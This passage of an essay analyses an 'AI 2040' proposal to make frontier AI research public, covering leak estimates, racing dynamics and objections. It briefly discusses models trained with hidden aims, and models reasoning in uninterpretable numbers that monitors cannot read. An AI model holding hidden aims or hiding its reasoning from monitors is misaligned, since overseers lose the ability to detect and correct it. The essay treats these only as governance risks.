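The authors compare this regime with three alternatives. The percentages are their estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak.

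| Regime | Who can see the research | What may leave the research data centre | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost anything except weights and some data, within the limit; weights go only to inference data centres | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site | Approved reports, weights for inference data centres, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
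| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or communicate with outsiders | Weights for inference data centres | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Nothing new | None |

The authors call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. Even total transparency would not leak everything, because some progress consists of large datasets that would stay in the opaque database. Filtered transparency would leak almost half, because researchers could remember an idea and take it home.

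If, for example, public projects reduce the compute needed for a given ability tenfold, a covert project that gets 67% of that progress under full publicity, measured on a logarithmic scale, needs 10^0.67 ≈ 4.7 times less compute than before. The reduction is about threefold with filtered transparency and 1.4-fold with algorithmic security. On these figures, full publicity helps a covert project substantially more than filtered transparency does, but filtered transparency already helps it a lot.

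The estimates don't include a time period, though a method that leaks within a day is worth much more to a competitor than one that leaks after two years. The authors would like security experts to make forecasts that include timing. They prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

### Openness and the race

Bostrom wrote his analysis when most leading companies published a lot of their research. He considered how openness would affect the control problem, which is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good.

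He worries mainly that publishing algorithms and code would narrow the gaps between developers, since they would then differ mainly in their chips and data. A developer with a small lead would lose it by pausing for safety work, or by using a safe system that runs more slowly than an unsafe one. In his example, the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is ready.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. An American developer with that lead could do six months of safety work and still be two months ahead. If publication halved the lead to four months, the same work would leave the developer two months behind. Companies take their lead into account, as Anthropic did when it revised its pause policy.

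*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about rivals can also increase it, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows a rival is close has a stronger reason to take a risk. But the model assumes that the first AI will be transformative, which makes finishing second look very bad. Teams that expected to share the benefits would have less reason to cut corners.

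Bostrom judges different kinds of openness separately. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things, and generally welcomes openness about goals and governance because it builds trust. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but might intensify the race to develop advanced AI. Openness about algorithms and code does the most harm near the end of the race, because knowledge published years earlier would probably have spread by then anyway. A company could publish early and become secretive later, but then it could not credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

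Under the AI 2040 plan, a developer could pause even without a lead because the agreement would slow its competitors too. Transparency would let each country check that the other was complying. Bostrom's warning therefore applies much more strongly to publication without such an agreement. If the United States alone ordered its labs to publish their algorithms, it would shorten its lead without slowing anyone else.

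### What full publicity might achieve

Supporters of public disclosure hope above all that it will lead to better decisions. Today, officials who want to know whether a training method is dangerous often have to ask employees of the company that uses it. If the research were public, academics and competitors could publish their own analyses, and a court could judge whether a regulator had treated a company fairly. A company planning to break the rules could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for. But searching the records would take a lot of computing, as METR's study of the Hugging Face transcripts did. Without grants, the best-funded readers would probably be other AI companies.

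Wider access to the latest models would also let many more people work on safety. It would help people who want to make models more capable too, but Bostrom gives a reason to expect safety to benefit more. A team can easily fool itself about whether its own system is safe, whereas it can quickly test whether the system is capable. Outsiders are therefore more useful for safety work, where objective feedback is harder to get.

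Public training records would make it harder to build a model with hidden aims, such as secretly favouring its developer or a government. Planned Obsolescence points out that armed forces may come to depend on such models. But the plan's protection is incomplete, because much of the training data would be in the opaque database. Outsiders would have to rely on AI systems to check it, and those systems might have hidden aims too. Publishing the weights would let outsiders examine a model more directly, but it would also let anyone remove the model's safeguards.

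Disclosure would also reduce what a developer gains from an advance it would otherwise keep secret. Today's models often reason in readable words, which helps monitors notice bad intentions. Suppose Kestrel could build a more capable model by letting it reason in numbers that nobody can interpret. Its rival Tarn might do the same for fear of falling behind. If everyone could see and copy Kestrel's method immediately, Kestrel would gain little, and Tarn could safely wait until Kestrel made a serious attempt.

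This argument is only partly convincing. Bostrom lists several reasons why companies do research they can't keep to themselves. Competitors need time to copy an idea, talented researchers like to publish, and a company may own something that the idea makes more valuable. For AI companies, chips are a good example of such an asset. The company with the most chips can profit from a better algorithm even if everyone else has it. Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and openness did not stop companies from investing heavily in what came next. The AI 2040 plan therefore includes direct limits on algorithmic progress as well as transparency.

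### Objections and replies

The plan acknowledges that publicity would help competitors and covert projects. It would protect the weights and slow the development of new algorithms so that there is less to leak. It also aims to let lagging companies catch up, to avoid a world in which one company or country controls the best AI. A reader who fears covert projects more than concentrated power will prefer one of the more secretive regimes. The leak estimates are too rough to settle the choice.

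**Companies would lose their trade secrets.** Planned Obsolescence, which supports the plan, admits that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China and force powerful companies into "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP". It expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan, but argues that safer development is worth more than what would be lost. Both Planned Obsolescence and the METR employee accept more limited regimes as a fallback, and METR's embedded assessments are an early attempt at one.

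If Tarn had to publish every test in which its model misbehaved, it might run fewer of them to avoid embarrassment, as the plan acknowledges. But under total transparency, outsiders with their own computing time could run the tests that Tarn avoided. The problem is therefore worse under partial disclosure, where only Tarn and a few auditors can test the model. A rule specifying which tests a developer must run would help in either case.

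**Governments could spy on ordinary users.** They would verify the agreement by monitoring data centres that also handle people's private questions. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would cap consumers' fully unrecorded use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and recorded use at 100 billion, a million times more. The critic sees nothing that would force the two governments to respect even the small unrecorded share. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse if a few companies or a single government controlled AI, and that the plan would still work with far more unrecorded use. That concession is reasonable, but it does not answer the point about enforcement. Publishing research does not in itself require anyone to read customers' conversations, so a government could adopt most of the proposal's transparency measures without this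 monitoring.

Watching research does not stop it. The plan describes a Chinese company that, in 2031, finds a promising way for models to learn on the job. Outsiders notice, American experts call it too dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes in this way, and that the plan contains no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. The author replies that muddling through with good information is still better than doing so without it. That is probably true, but a government might hesitate to open its research to a rival before it knew how they would settle disagreements.

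People who want to halt frontier research raise a more basic version of this objection. They think the existing evidence of danger should already have persuaded the world to stop, so more evidence is unlikely to change many minds. The free exchange of ideas has also driven much of AI's progress, and publication might speed it up further. They therefore consider the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues safer, because it restricts the research itself. Supporters of the AI 2040 plan answer that their plan would also ban practices that most countries considered unsafe, after an open discussion of the evidence.

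The two sides disagree about what governments would do with the information. Supporters of publicity expect informed citizens and rival states to force good decisions, while supporters of a ban expect them to argue until it is too late. They also disagree about whether an agreement with China could hold. If it could, a developer would not need a secret lead to pause; otherwise, publishing algorithms might remove the last chance of a careful frontrunner finishing first.

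Expectations about AI matter just as much. People who think AI will remain an ordinary, if very useful, technology have little reason to destroy valuable trade secrets, and may find the Foundation for American Innovation's four measures sufficient. But others who expect AI systems to far exceed human ability within a few years, and to give overwhelming power to whoever controls them, may see those secrets as part of the danger.
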